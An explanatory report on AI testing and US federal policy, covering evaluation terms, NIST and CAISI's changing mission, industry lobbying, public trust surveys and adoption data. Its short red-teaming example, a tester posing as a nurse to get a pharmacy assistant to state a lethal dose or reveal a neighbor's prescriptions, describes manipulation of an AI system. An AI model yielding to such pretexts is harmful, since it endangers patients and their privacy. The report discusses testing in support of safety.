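# Testing AI systems to earn public trust, and the place of testing in US federal policy

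## What AI testing is and which federal bodies do it

AI testing examines what an AI system does, how well it does it, and what harm it causes. As with brakes or medicines, buyers want to know whether the product works, makers want to find faults before their customers do, and governments want to know whether it is dangerous. In the United States, AI companies do most of the testing themselves. The federal government writes guidance, runs some tests of its own, and sets conditions on the AI its agencies buy.

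### The kinds of test, on one example

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about their medicines, such as whether they can drink alcohol while taking a particular antibiotic or what to do after a missed dose.

The pharmacy chain's system is built around a model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to reply to whatever someone types. The chain rents the model from an AI company, and a law firm may be using the same one to draft contracts. The chain has added written instructions, a database of drug leaflets, and a rule that passes certain questions to a human pharmacist. The system consists of the model and these additions, so testing the model alone gives only limited evidence about how the system will perform. The model may correctly answer a question about two clashing drugs on its own, then get it wrong on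 the website because the database supplied an out-of-date leaflet. Conversely, a model that is poor at arithmetic does little damage if the system sends every dose calculation to an ordinary calculator.

An evaluation is any systematic measurement of what an AI system does, how well it does it, and what harms it causes. The chain would be running an evaluation if it put 500 questions from its phone line to the assistant and had pharmacists grade the answers, but not if a manager tried the assistant for ten minutes and liked it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, defines evaluations more narrowly, as how the industry assesses "performance and reliability". That definition leaves out harm, which is a pharmacy's main concern.

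A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A pharmacy chain might run a thousand multiple-choice questions on drug interactions through four models before picking one. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but customers rarely phrase their questions like exam questions, so the scores may not reflect how well a model would answer them.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. A tester might pose as a nurse to get the assistant to state a lethal dose, or try to make it reveal a neighbor's prescriptions. In a field test, the system meets real users or realistic working conditions. The chain could switch the assistant on for ten branches for a month and have a pharmacist read every conversation. This would show things an exam could not, such as customers skipping the second paragraph of every answer, where the warnings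 are.

Federal documents call all this TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, for example whether the assistant refers every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. Validation checks whether the system suits its intended use, which here means whether customers end up taking their medicines properly. An assistant can pass verification but fail validation if its specification overlooks people who take six drugs at once.

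The remaining terms concern who vouches for the result. An audit checks evidence against stated criteria, and it may cover a company's procedures as well as its models. An auditor might only check whether the pharmacy chain retested its assistant after the AI company replaced the model, without putting any questions to the assistant. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organization meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. The rules for accreditation matter a good deal once companies start choosing their own testers.

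### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. The two come apart easily.

People can trust a bad AI system and distrust a good one. Suppose the assistant is quick, polite and fluent, and never expresses doubt. Customers love it, but it gets one children's dose in twenty wrong. Hardly anyone notices, because a parent who gives slightly too much of a medicine seldom finds out. Suppose also that a rival chain has an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than the staff on its phone line, but customers refuse to use it because they read a news story about another company's chatbot.

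Testing bears directly on trustworthiness because it finds errors, such as an assistant giving wrong doses. It affects trust only if people hear about the results and believe whoever reports them. Policy documents tend to conflate trust with trustworthiness. The White House's 2025 plan, as AGORA reproduces it, lists "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" among the reasons that sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI. That distrust is a problem to fix only if it is mistaken. Customers are right to avoid an assistant that gives wrong doses, and a campaign to win them over would make things worse.

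### NIST and the other agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, according to a congressional staff briefing for the House Science Committee's January hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST splits its AI work between its long-standing Information Technology Laboratory and a small, newer center that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That center has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of the time since June 2025.

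Four other bodies come up repeatedly:

- The Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, writes the rules on what testing agencies must do before they rely on AI in important decisions.
- The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, runs USAi, a service through which agencies can try commercial models. CAISI has agreed to support evaluation at that stage of procurement, according to NIST.
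- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories and three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and funds AI research that includes classified national security projects, the House Science Committee noted.
- The National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, received the job in 2024 of running classified tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks.

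### One center, three names

At the end of October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when training one and to share their safety test results, as described in ITPro's *Biden Administration seeks industry views on AI safety guidelines*. On November 1 the administration announced a new body inside NIST, the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the lead on "AI safety and trust". Its tasks included developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study new risks and "address known impacts". Law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) adds algorithmic discrimination and privacy to the list. A year later the Department of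 Commerce had agreements with leading AI companies, a consortium of about 280 members, and one completed pre-release test of an advanced model.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the order. Fortune (2025) noted that this did not abolish the institute, but called it "effectively done for" because the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The institute survived, and on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, which removed "safety" from its name.

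The mission also changed. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, look for backdoors in adversaries' AI, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content were dropped from its list, but testing and voluntary agreements with AI developers stayed. This narrowed what CAISI would do for the pharmacy's customers. A wrong dose for a child is a demonstrable risk in the ordinary sense, but not a national security risk, so CAISI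 would address it only indirectly, through the guidance it helps to write.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before public release, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements were part of a policy shift toward safety, although observers had expected CAISI to move away from safety and toward speeding AI up. The same shift includes Executive Order 14409, on federal testing of frontier models, and the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed with Trump on September 29.

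Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lasted four days as CAISI's director. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's latest AI order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

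The third name came from an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) found in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still write "AI", but CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, which match the six from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This renaming therefore changed almost nothing on paper, whereas the previous one came with a new mission.

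CAISSI's staff may be starting to answer to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, according to a report by The Information carried in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official in that report blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics in that story feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring prominence and money. The center could use more money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.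 Both accounts of the move rest on unnamed sources, so the final arrangement is uncertain.

As of December 2026 the center is still publishing some research, although the same story said it had stopped. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The pause that officials ordered in June concerned reports on particular models, the ones the public would most want to read.

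### What the Action Plan asked for

The Trump administration's main statement on testing is a short passage in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the White House released on July 23, 2025 after collecting more than 10,000 public comments. The passage, headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", says rigorous evaluations could be a critical tool for measuring AI in regulated industries. It suggests that regulators should, over time, "explore" using them when applying existing law. It then recommends five actions, which all involve publishing, funding or convening and would not require companies to test anything.

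The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reviewed all 103 of the plan's recommendations after a year in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The table lists the five recommendations on evaluation alongside what the Wilson Center and NIST have reported. A testbed, a term that appears twice, is a controlled facility with data, computers and staff where people can try out and measure AI systems.

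| What the plan asked for | What has happened |
|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines so that agencies can evaluate AI for their own missions and for compliance with existing law | NIST has published documents on the statistics of evaluating language models and on the practices and challenges of checking AI after deployment |
| NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies to support the science of measuring AI | NIST is launching a closed-off testbed for researchers |
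| CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers | The Wilson Center reported nothing on these |
| The Department of Energy and NSF to invest in testbeds for trying AI in secure, real-world settings | NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems, among other fields, by the Wilson Center's account |
| The Department of Commerce to convene the NIST AI Consortium on new measurement methods | The consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to NIST |

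Across the whole plan, as of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven recommendations for which the administration had completed a public administrative output, 54 that it had partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that nobody outside government could verify. These counts slightly overstate the plan's progress because an agency gets credit for issuing a document, and the Wilson Center found the record strongest for recommendations that required only a document.

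The Wilson Center saw more progress in model evaluation than in some other areas. It cited CAISI's published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyberattack capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. This work matches the parts of the plan that asked CAISI to study Chinese models and national security risks more closely than it matches the passage on an evaluations ecosystem, which was meant to help agencies across the government learn to test the systems they use.

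The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings in buying AI, protecting critical infrastructure or anything else. It also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The Wilson Center thought industry confusion about what benchmarks are good for could explain why it found no record of CAISI's findings being used. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* offers a simpler explanation, which is that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

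## Why industry groups want stronger testing before wider adoption

No AI company has to follow CAISI's advice, yet several trade associations that represent AI companies want Congress to write the center into law and give it more money. They usually argue that better testing would lead people to trust AI more and therefore use it more. This is a weaker claim than saying that no hospital or bank should use an AI system until somebody has tested it for that job. Five large associations have set out positions on testing since early 2025, and none of them asked anyone to delay using AI until it had been tested.

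### What five associations have asked for

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and leading frontier AI labs. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) asked the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf to put CAISI into law and increase its funding. He cited cybersecurity, because the newest models can find and fix software flaws very fast and CAISI measures what they can do. He did not argue that CAISI's tests would win over hesitant US customers.

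The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents business software makers, made a similarly narrow case. In May, when CAISI announced its new role in testing frontier models, BSA (2026) called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for the science of evaluation. BSA wants the federal government to lead this testing because of the national security stakes, and wants companies to take part voluntarily.

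Paul Lekas, head of public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), said that NIST was uniquely placed to write the guidance and benchmarks "necessary for AI development". His statement appears in a set of endorsements published as Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). Lekas also wanted new testbeds and more resources for NIST, and said that the work would help to promote "trusted U.S. AI tech abroad". He described the benchmarks as necessary for developing AI, but did not say that customers should wait for them before adopting it.

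The US Chamber of Commerce has been the most specific about the tests themselves. In its response to NIST's outline for a standard on TEVV, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said red teaming should be at the core of the standard, not in an optional appendix. It also asked NIST to add "purple teaming", in which the people attacking a system work with the people defending it to fix the flaws they find. The Chamber also wanted more on AI agents that act without human oversight, continuous monitoring after launch, a common scale for how serious a flaw is, and checks on where a model came from. However, it wants the standard to be voluntary, so companies would not have to follow any of these recommendations.

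Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, came closest to linking testing with adoption when it wrote in its 2025 comments on the coming AI Action Plan that well-designed policies on risk management can reduce harm, "increasing public trust in AI and advancing adoption of the technology". Testing is only one part of risk management, and Business Roundtable said only that such policies can have these effects. Salesforce, a software company, was blunter in its own comments on the plan, writing that trust in AI "remains elusive" among consumers and businesses, and that guidelines and frameworks could help with "closing the trust gap and increasing AI adoption". Schlenoff later quoted this passage in slides about NIST's work.

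### The letters of February and April 2026

On February 12, 2026, ten associations wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The signers included ITI, BSA, SIIA, the American Bankers Association, and groups for carmakers, consumer electronics and telecommunications. The Department of Commerce was preparing "targeted modifications" to align the framework with the administration's agenda. The signers asked the department to leave the core unchanged, arguing that the framework works and is "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based", according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026). They added that companies had invested heavily in implementing it.

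The framework does not set a passing score. These companies value it because it lets a bank and its software supplier use the same terms for the same risks, and a rewrite would lose some of those shared terms. The letter is therefore good evidence that industry finds shared federal guidance useful, but weaker evidence that it wants more testing.

In the April 21 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other signers urged House appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work, including CAISI. Companies such as Workday and Trustible signed, as did the trade associations SIIA and the Alliance for Digital Innovation. Civil society groups and universities outnumbered them, including Public Knowledge, New America's Open Technology Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Carnegie Mellon. ITI, BSA, the Chamber and Business Roundtable did not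 sign.

The signers argued that NIST could find ways to measure what AI systems can do, where they fall short and what risks they pose, and that this would "build public trust in AI to foster continued innovation" while protecting the public. They called standards, test methods and evaluation techniques "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". So in their view, good regulation has to wait for testing, but companies can keep selling AI and customers can keep using it in the meantime.

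This wording probably helped bring such different organizations together. A software company can sign in the hope that test results will bring in customers, while a consumer group can sign because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on wrong answers until somebody works out how to count them. The two may disagree completely about whether the eventual rules should be compulsory, but they did not have to settle that to ask for a larger budget.

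### Why a shared test might help buyers

The associations tend to give little of the reasoning behind their conclusion. The argument for it has four parts, which economists and lawyers would recognize from other industries.

Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an AI system. The economist George Akerlof worked out the consequences of this kind of problem in a 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, a lemon being a car with hidden faults. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the pharmacy assistants on sale are good, and each good one is worth $100,000 a year to a pharmacy chain and costs its maker $70,000 to supply. The other half are bad, worth $20,000 to the chain and costing $10,000 to supply. A chain that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the makers of good assistants lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave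 the market. Buyers then realize that only bad assistants are left and will pay no more than $20,000. Each lost sale of a good assistant would have left the buyer and seller a combined $30,000 better off. A test that buyers trusted would bring the good assistants back, provided it cost less than $30,000 per sale.

In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are lemons, but an AI company may have little idea how its model will handle a particular pharmacy's questions. Testing therefore has to establish the product's quality for the seller as well as the buyer. Buyers can also protect themselves in ways the simple theory leaves out, such as trying an assistant for a month, canceling the contract or asking another chain about its experience. These defenses work well for faults that show up quickly, such as slow replies, but not for the occasional wrong dose that no parent notices.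 The lemons argument is therefore strongest where mistakes are rare, hidden or slow to do damage.

Another argument for shared testing is that it saves money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 pharmacy chains are choosing among the same five models, and that a decent test of one model costs $50,000. If every chain tests every model, they spend $100 million and get mostly the same answers. If one laboratory instead spends $1 million testing each model and publishes the results, the shared tests cost $5 million, and each has twenty times the budget. Each chain still has to test its finished system, with its own leaflets and instructions. At $50,000 a chain, that adds $20 million, bringing the total to $25 million, a quarter of what the chains would have spent separately. No single chain has much reason to pay for the shared tests, because its rivals could read the results for free.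 This is the standard argument for having taxpayers fund them.

Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, has described the same need, saying that organizations adopting AI have to be able to work out "which should I adopt, which is best for my use cases" (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026).

Courts and insurers could also use a shared test to judge whether a company was careful. If the assistant gives a wrong dose and a child falls ill, the family may sue the pharmacy for negligence. The court will then ask whether the pharmacy met the standard of care, meaning the level of caution that the law expects. With no accepted way to test such an assistant, neither the pharmacy's lawyers nor its insurer can predict the answer. If there were a recognized test, a pharmacy chain could show the jury that it had run the test and acted on the results,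 or would have to explain why it hadn't. An insurer could also set premiums based on whether a chain had done so.

Pierson (2025), writing for Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, told the White House that AI "creates legal uncertainty" and proposed trying out private bodies that would certify that AI products comply with federal law. Even a good certificate would probably not settle a lawsuit, because a court could find the industry's preferred test inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although radios were not yet standard in the industry. The judges decided that an entire industry could be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

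Industry groups also argue that one federal testing method would spare companies many different state ones. Business Roundtable cited a count of more than 700 AI bills in 47 states by March 2025, as many as in all of 2024. Most bills never become law, so the count overstates the burden, but the worry is reasonable. If three states each required their own test for AI pharmacy assistants, a chain operating in all three would pay for three tests and might end up running three versions of its assistant.

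This is a good argument for a common test, but it does not by itself justify stopping states from making rules. Many states base their building codes on the same privately written model code but amend and enforce their own versions. States could likewise all adopt a NIST test for advice about medicine but set different pass marks.

### What the groups stand to gain

The associations support testing on terms that suit their members. They want testing to be voluntary and to help sales abroad, and they want federal law to displace state law (preemption).

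They are open about all three. The Chamber says that voluntary standards leave room for rapid changes in technology "while ensuring accountability and public trust". Business Roundtable asked for federal AI legislation "with strong preemption". On exports, Flynn told senators that allied governments were expressing concerns about the security, privacy and reliability of American technology, and called those concerns unfounded. Flynn also asked the US government to press other countries to drop their own certification requirements where international certifications already exist. An American test that foreign buyers respected would help in those conversations.

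The export goal makes CAISI's job awkward. A March 2026 NIST presentation listed the center's focus areas, including supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The center is therefore supposed to find flaws in American models and also encourage people to use them. The two jobs fit together when the models do well, but publishing a bad result could lose an American company a foreign contract.

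The associations can have an interest and still be right. Pharmacies would benefit from knowing which assistants give wrong doses, whatever the motives of those who paid for the test. But the associations' interests help explain why they ask the government to develop methods and fund laboratories, and do not ask it to keep failing products off the market.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, thinks the arrangement could do real harm. Its *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* urges opposition to weak federal standards written by industry because they "effectively function as a moratorium" on stronger state rules. For example, a state might require every AI pharmacy assistant to pass a test on children's doses before launch. Congress could then pass a law that overrides state AI rules and points companies to a voluntary federal guide. Even if the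 federal test were better than the state's, a pharmacy chain could legally skip it, and children in that state would lose the protection of a required test.

The associations' filings contain a partial answer. Business Roundtable says many uses of AI already fall under federal laws for particular topics and sectors, so companies still face legal limits where there are no special AI rules. It also says a federal law that preempts state laws should protect consumers as well as give businesses certainty. The Chamber's point about flexibility has some merit too, because a state that wrote a detailed test into law in 2024 would now be testing for the weaknesses of models that hardly anyone uses.

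Either side could be right, depending on what the federal law contains. AI Now's objection is correct if the law overrides state laws and offers only guidance, but much weaker if the law also requires testing in their place. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would combine a broad federal framework with three years of preemption.

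### How much people trust AI

The associations' argument assumes that people distrust AI and that this stops them from using it. Surveys strongly support the first half.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of what Americans think of AI and how they use it. Gallup and Bentley University ask a question about trust in businesses every year, and Gallup published the latest answers in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI itself in a poll for The Economist.

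| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% had little or none |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had "a lot" or "some" |
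| YouGov | Americans, February 13–16, 2026 | Trust in AI | 58% had not much or none |

Public trust in businesses' use of AI is low and has fluctuated. When Gallup first asked in 2023, 21% of Americans trusted businesses on AI. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that the figure had reached 31% by May 2025, based on a web survey of 3,007 adults. It fell to 27% this year, with the steepest fall among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Since the 2025 survey, the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 31% to 39%.

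Findings from abroad are slightly more positive. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The study, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was needed, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The survey is now almost two years old and AI changes quickly, but its breadth still makes it useful.

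A person can think a chatbot gives good answers and still expect the company behind it to misuse their data. In the Pew survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and a test of whether a pharmacy assistant gives the right dose would not reassure them. Democrats used to have more faith than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, and now they have less. Some of the distrust is therefore about who is in charge in Washington, and a better benchmark is unlikely to reduce it.

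In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI systems before release, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. 54% said the US government should write rules for the companies developing AI, and only 16% would let each company write its own. The public is thus closer than the trade associations to saying that AI should wait for testing. People who want tests may still not believe the results, and the evidence on whether they do comes mainly from experiments with labels and certificates.

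### Use has grown anyway

AI use has risen quickly, which suggests that distrust is not keeping most people away. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between. About a quarter used them every day.

Business use is harder to pin down because surveys count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms had adopted AI. Another found that 41% of workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in their jobs. The third estimated that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be roughly right. If nine firms had one worker each and a tenth had 91, and only the big firm used AI, with about half its staff using it, then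 10% of firms would have adopted AI, about 45% of workers would use it and 91% would work for a firm that did. Most American firms are very small, so a survey that counts every firm equally tends to give the lowest number.

That lowest number comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, as cited in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The Bureau then broadened its question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, which raised the figure and means the two series can't be joined. Under the new wording, the share had reached 19.8% by early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reported Bureau of Economic Analysis research that put it at just over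 21% for the second quarter as a whole. The recent growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, with no significant change among smaller ones.

AI use keeps growing even though so few people trust the technology, partly because people often use it for things they can check. Somebody who asks a chatbot to draft an email will probably read the draft before sending it, and can fix any mistakes. In the Pew survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 20% used them to get medical advice. Firms show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to a special set of Census questions on AI, which had a response rate of around 10%. Writing and editing was by far the most common task for which workers used generative AI, at 85%.

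AI also reaches people who never chose to use it. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. Employees have little say when their company switches to an AI help desk.

Some people rely on AI more than their stated distrust would suggest. In the 47-country survey, two thirds of respondents said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they were making mistakes in their work because of AI. More trust would not help these people, and test results might help them most by showing where they should rely on AI less.

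Pew found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older people, yet adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Young people are using AI despite their distrust, which familiarity does not seem to be reducing.

The associations could reply that AI use would have grown even faster if people trusted AI more. The surveys cannot rule this out, because they don't show how fast use would have grown with more trust. Asking firms that don't use AI why they don't would be a better test of the claim.

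### What firms give as their reasons

The Census Bureau has asked firms this question. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, from data collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The state's rates of AI use are within about a percentage point of the national ones, so it is probably a fair guide to the country as a whole, although the reasons firms give could differ more.

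According to the NC Department of Commerce, 63% of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it did not apply to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, about 22% cited privacy or security, 13% thought the technology was not mature enough, and 7% said it was too expensive. Firms could give more than one reason.

Better testing might ease worries about privacy and security and about the technology's immaturity. Since about 56% of the state's firms had no plans to use AI, the first worry affected roughly one in eight of all firms in the state, and the second one in fourteen. Even if no firm had both worries, better tests could win over at most about a fifth of the state's firms, and in practice far fewer, because some had other reasons too. More than a third of all firms in the state saw no use for AI in their business, which better testing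 would not change.

The Federal Reserve Banks' Small Business Credit Survey also found doubts about quality among businesses already using AI. Accuracy was their top challenge, at 46%. A third of businesses had no plans to adopt AI, and over half of those said it was not applicable, according to America's SBDC, an association of small-business advice centers. But 30% said they preferred not to use AI, which could reflect anything from distrust to habit.

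The European Union's statistics office asked firms with at least 10 employees that had considered AI why they were not using it. Only 18% said it would not be useful, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Lack of expertise was the most common reason (70%), followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences (54%) and concerns about data protection and privacy (53%). European law is stricter than American law, so the legal figures might be lower in the United States.

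The American and European results are compatible. Most firms that do not use AI have never had a reason to look into it, so testing is irrelevant to them. Once a firm has found a use for AI and is deciding whether to adopt it, it starts to worry about who will check the system and what happens if it goes wrong. Shared tests would help with some of this, because a firm with no AI experts could read someone else's test results. The associations' argument therefore applies to fewer firms than they imply, but those firms matter because they are the closest to buying.

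### Where distrust does hold AI back

Such firms are most likely to be in regulated industries. Pierson reported that businesses in healthcare, energy and financial services "remain deeply hesitant" to build AI into their work, and that executives felt they were "wandering in the dark". This account comes from private conversations, many of them at events run by Fathom, which promotes the kind of independent verification that would solve the problem. The conversations help show what worries executives, but they cannot show how many share those worries.

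Finance is heavily regulated and is also one of the biggest users of AI, so regulation in general does not seem to deter firms from adopting it. The Census Bureau found that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. Allen found that adoption in finance had grown by 127% in the year to September 2025, and that 63% of finance workers used generative AI at work. Healthcare lags behind finance, though Allen noted that this may be partly because the government counts drug companies as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services.

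One plausible explanation for finance is that banks have spent decades checking the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan and to spot possible card fraud. They have staff who know how to test a model and some idea of what their regulators will ask, while a hospital's lawyers may have neither. If this explanation is right, experience with testing may matter more than how strict the rules are, which would help the associations' case.

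These figures also understate firms' caution, because they count any firm that uses AI for anything as a user. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and the most common was sales and marketing. A bank that writes its advertisements with AI but keeps it out of loan decisions counts as an adopter, as does a hospital that uses AI to summarize meetings but would not use it for prescriptions. If distrust is holding AI back, it may affect which tasks firms give AI more than how many firms use it.

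CAISI seems to have chosen the right areas to study. It planned workshops for April 2026 on barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education, and NIST asked for people with experience buying, evaluating and installing AI systems in those fields.

These people may need to know things that AI companies don't usually measure. Pierson described a hospital network that was using AI to review its contracts when its general counsel realized the tool was giving other customers similar advice on matters such as executive pay. If competing hospitals followed the same advice, their contracts would start to look alike, and the general counsel feared that this could break antitrust law. "We're lawyers; we don't know how to evaluate AI systems," the general counsel said. The tool might have scored perfectly on a contract law benchmark, but a tester would have had to compare the advice it gave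 different hospitals to spot this problem.

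## Turning a promise about an AI system into something a test can check

Every evaluation starts from a claim, which has to be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. No test can disprove "Our assistant gives reliable advice," because whoever made the promise can decide afterward what "reliable" meant. Turning the promise into a testable claim mostly means specifying what it left open before anyone sees the results.

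### A benefits chatbot and its 2% claim

Suppose a federal agency plans to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about a disability benefit, and promises that it will be accurate. Agency staff turn this into the claim that the chatbot gives a materially wrong answer about eligibility on no more than 2% of users' questions. This is much better than the original promise, but two honest testers could still disagree about whether the chatbot meets it.

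Two tests of an agency's benefits chatbot might not test the same system. The chatbot consists of a rented model, the agency's instructions and a database of benefit rules, and a change to any of these could change its answers. If the income limits rise every January, a good result in December is weak evidence that the answers will be right in February. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing calls evaluation results "time-bound" and gives changing environments as one reason. It also warns that a security check of the model alone would miss flaws in the surrounding infrastructure.

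The testers also need to know whose questions the promise covers. An employee writing test questions might ask, "What is the income limit for a married couple?" A user might type "husband moved out in march do i still get it". The chatbot could answer the first kind of question well and the second kind badly.

The agency also has to decide which questions the 2% limit applies to. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions in a month, 4,000 of them about eligibility, and the chatbot gets 120 of the eligibility questions materially wrong. Its error rate is 1.2% across all questions, which is within the limit, but 3% across eligibility questions, which is not. The agency should count only eligibility questions, since correct answers about office hours don't help someone who gets bad advice about a claim. Even then, the rate per question understates the risk to a person who asks several. At a 2% error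 rate, a user who asked five eligibility questions would have almost a 10% chance of getting at least one materially wrong answer, if errors were independent.

"Materially wrong" needs a definition that two graders would apply in the same way. The agency could count an answer as materially wrong if it would probably lead someone who believed it to apply when they don't qualify, fail to apply when they do, or miss a deadline. A true statement that omitted the one exception relevant to the user would count, but a misspelled form name would not. A chatbot that told everyone to phone the office would never be wrong, so the agency also has to decide how to treat non-answers. It could add a second claim, such as that the chatbot answers at least 90% of eligibility questions.

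The agency should base the threshold on how much harm it is prepared to accept. At a million eligibility questions a year, a 2% threshold would allow 20,000 materially wrong answers. The agency might reasonably set a stricter limit for telling eligible people that they don't qualify, since they may give up and never learn of the mistake.

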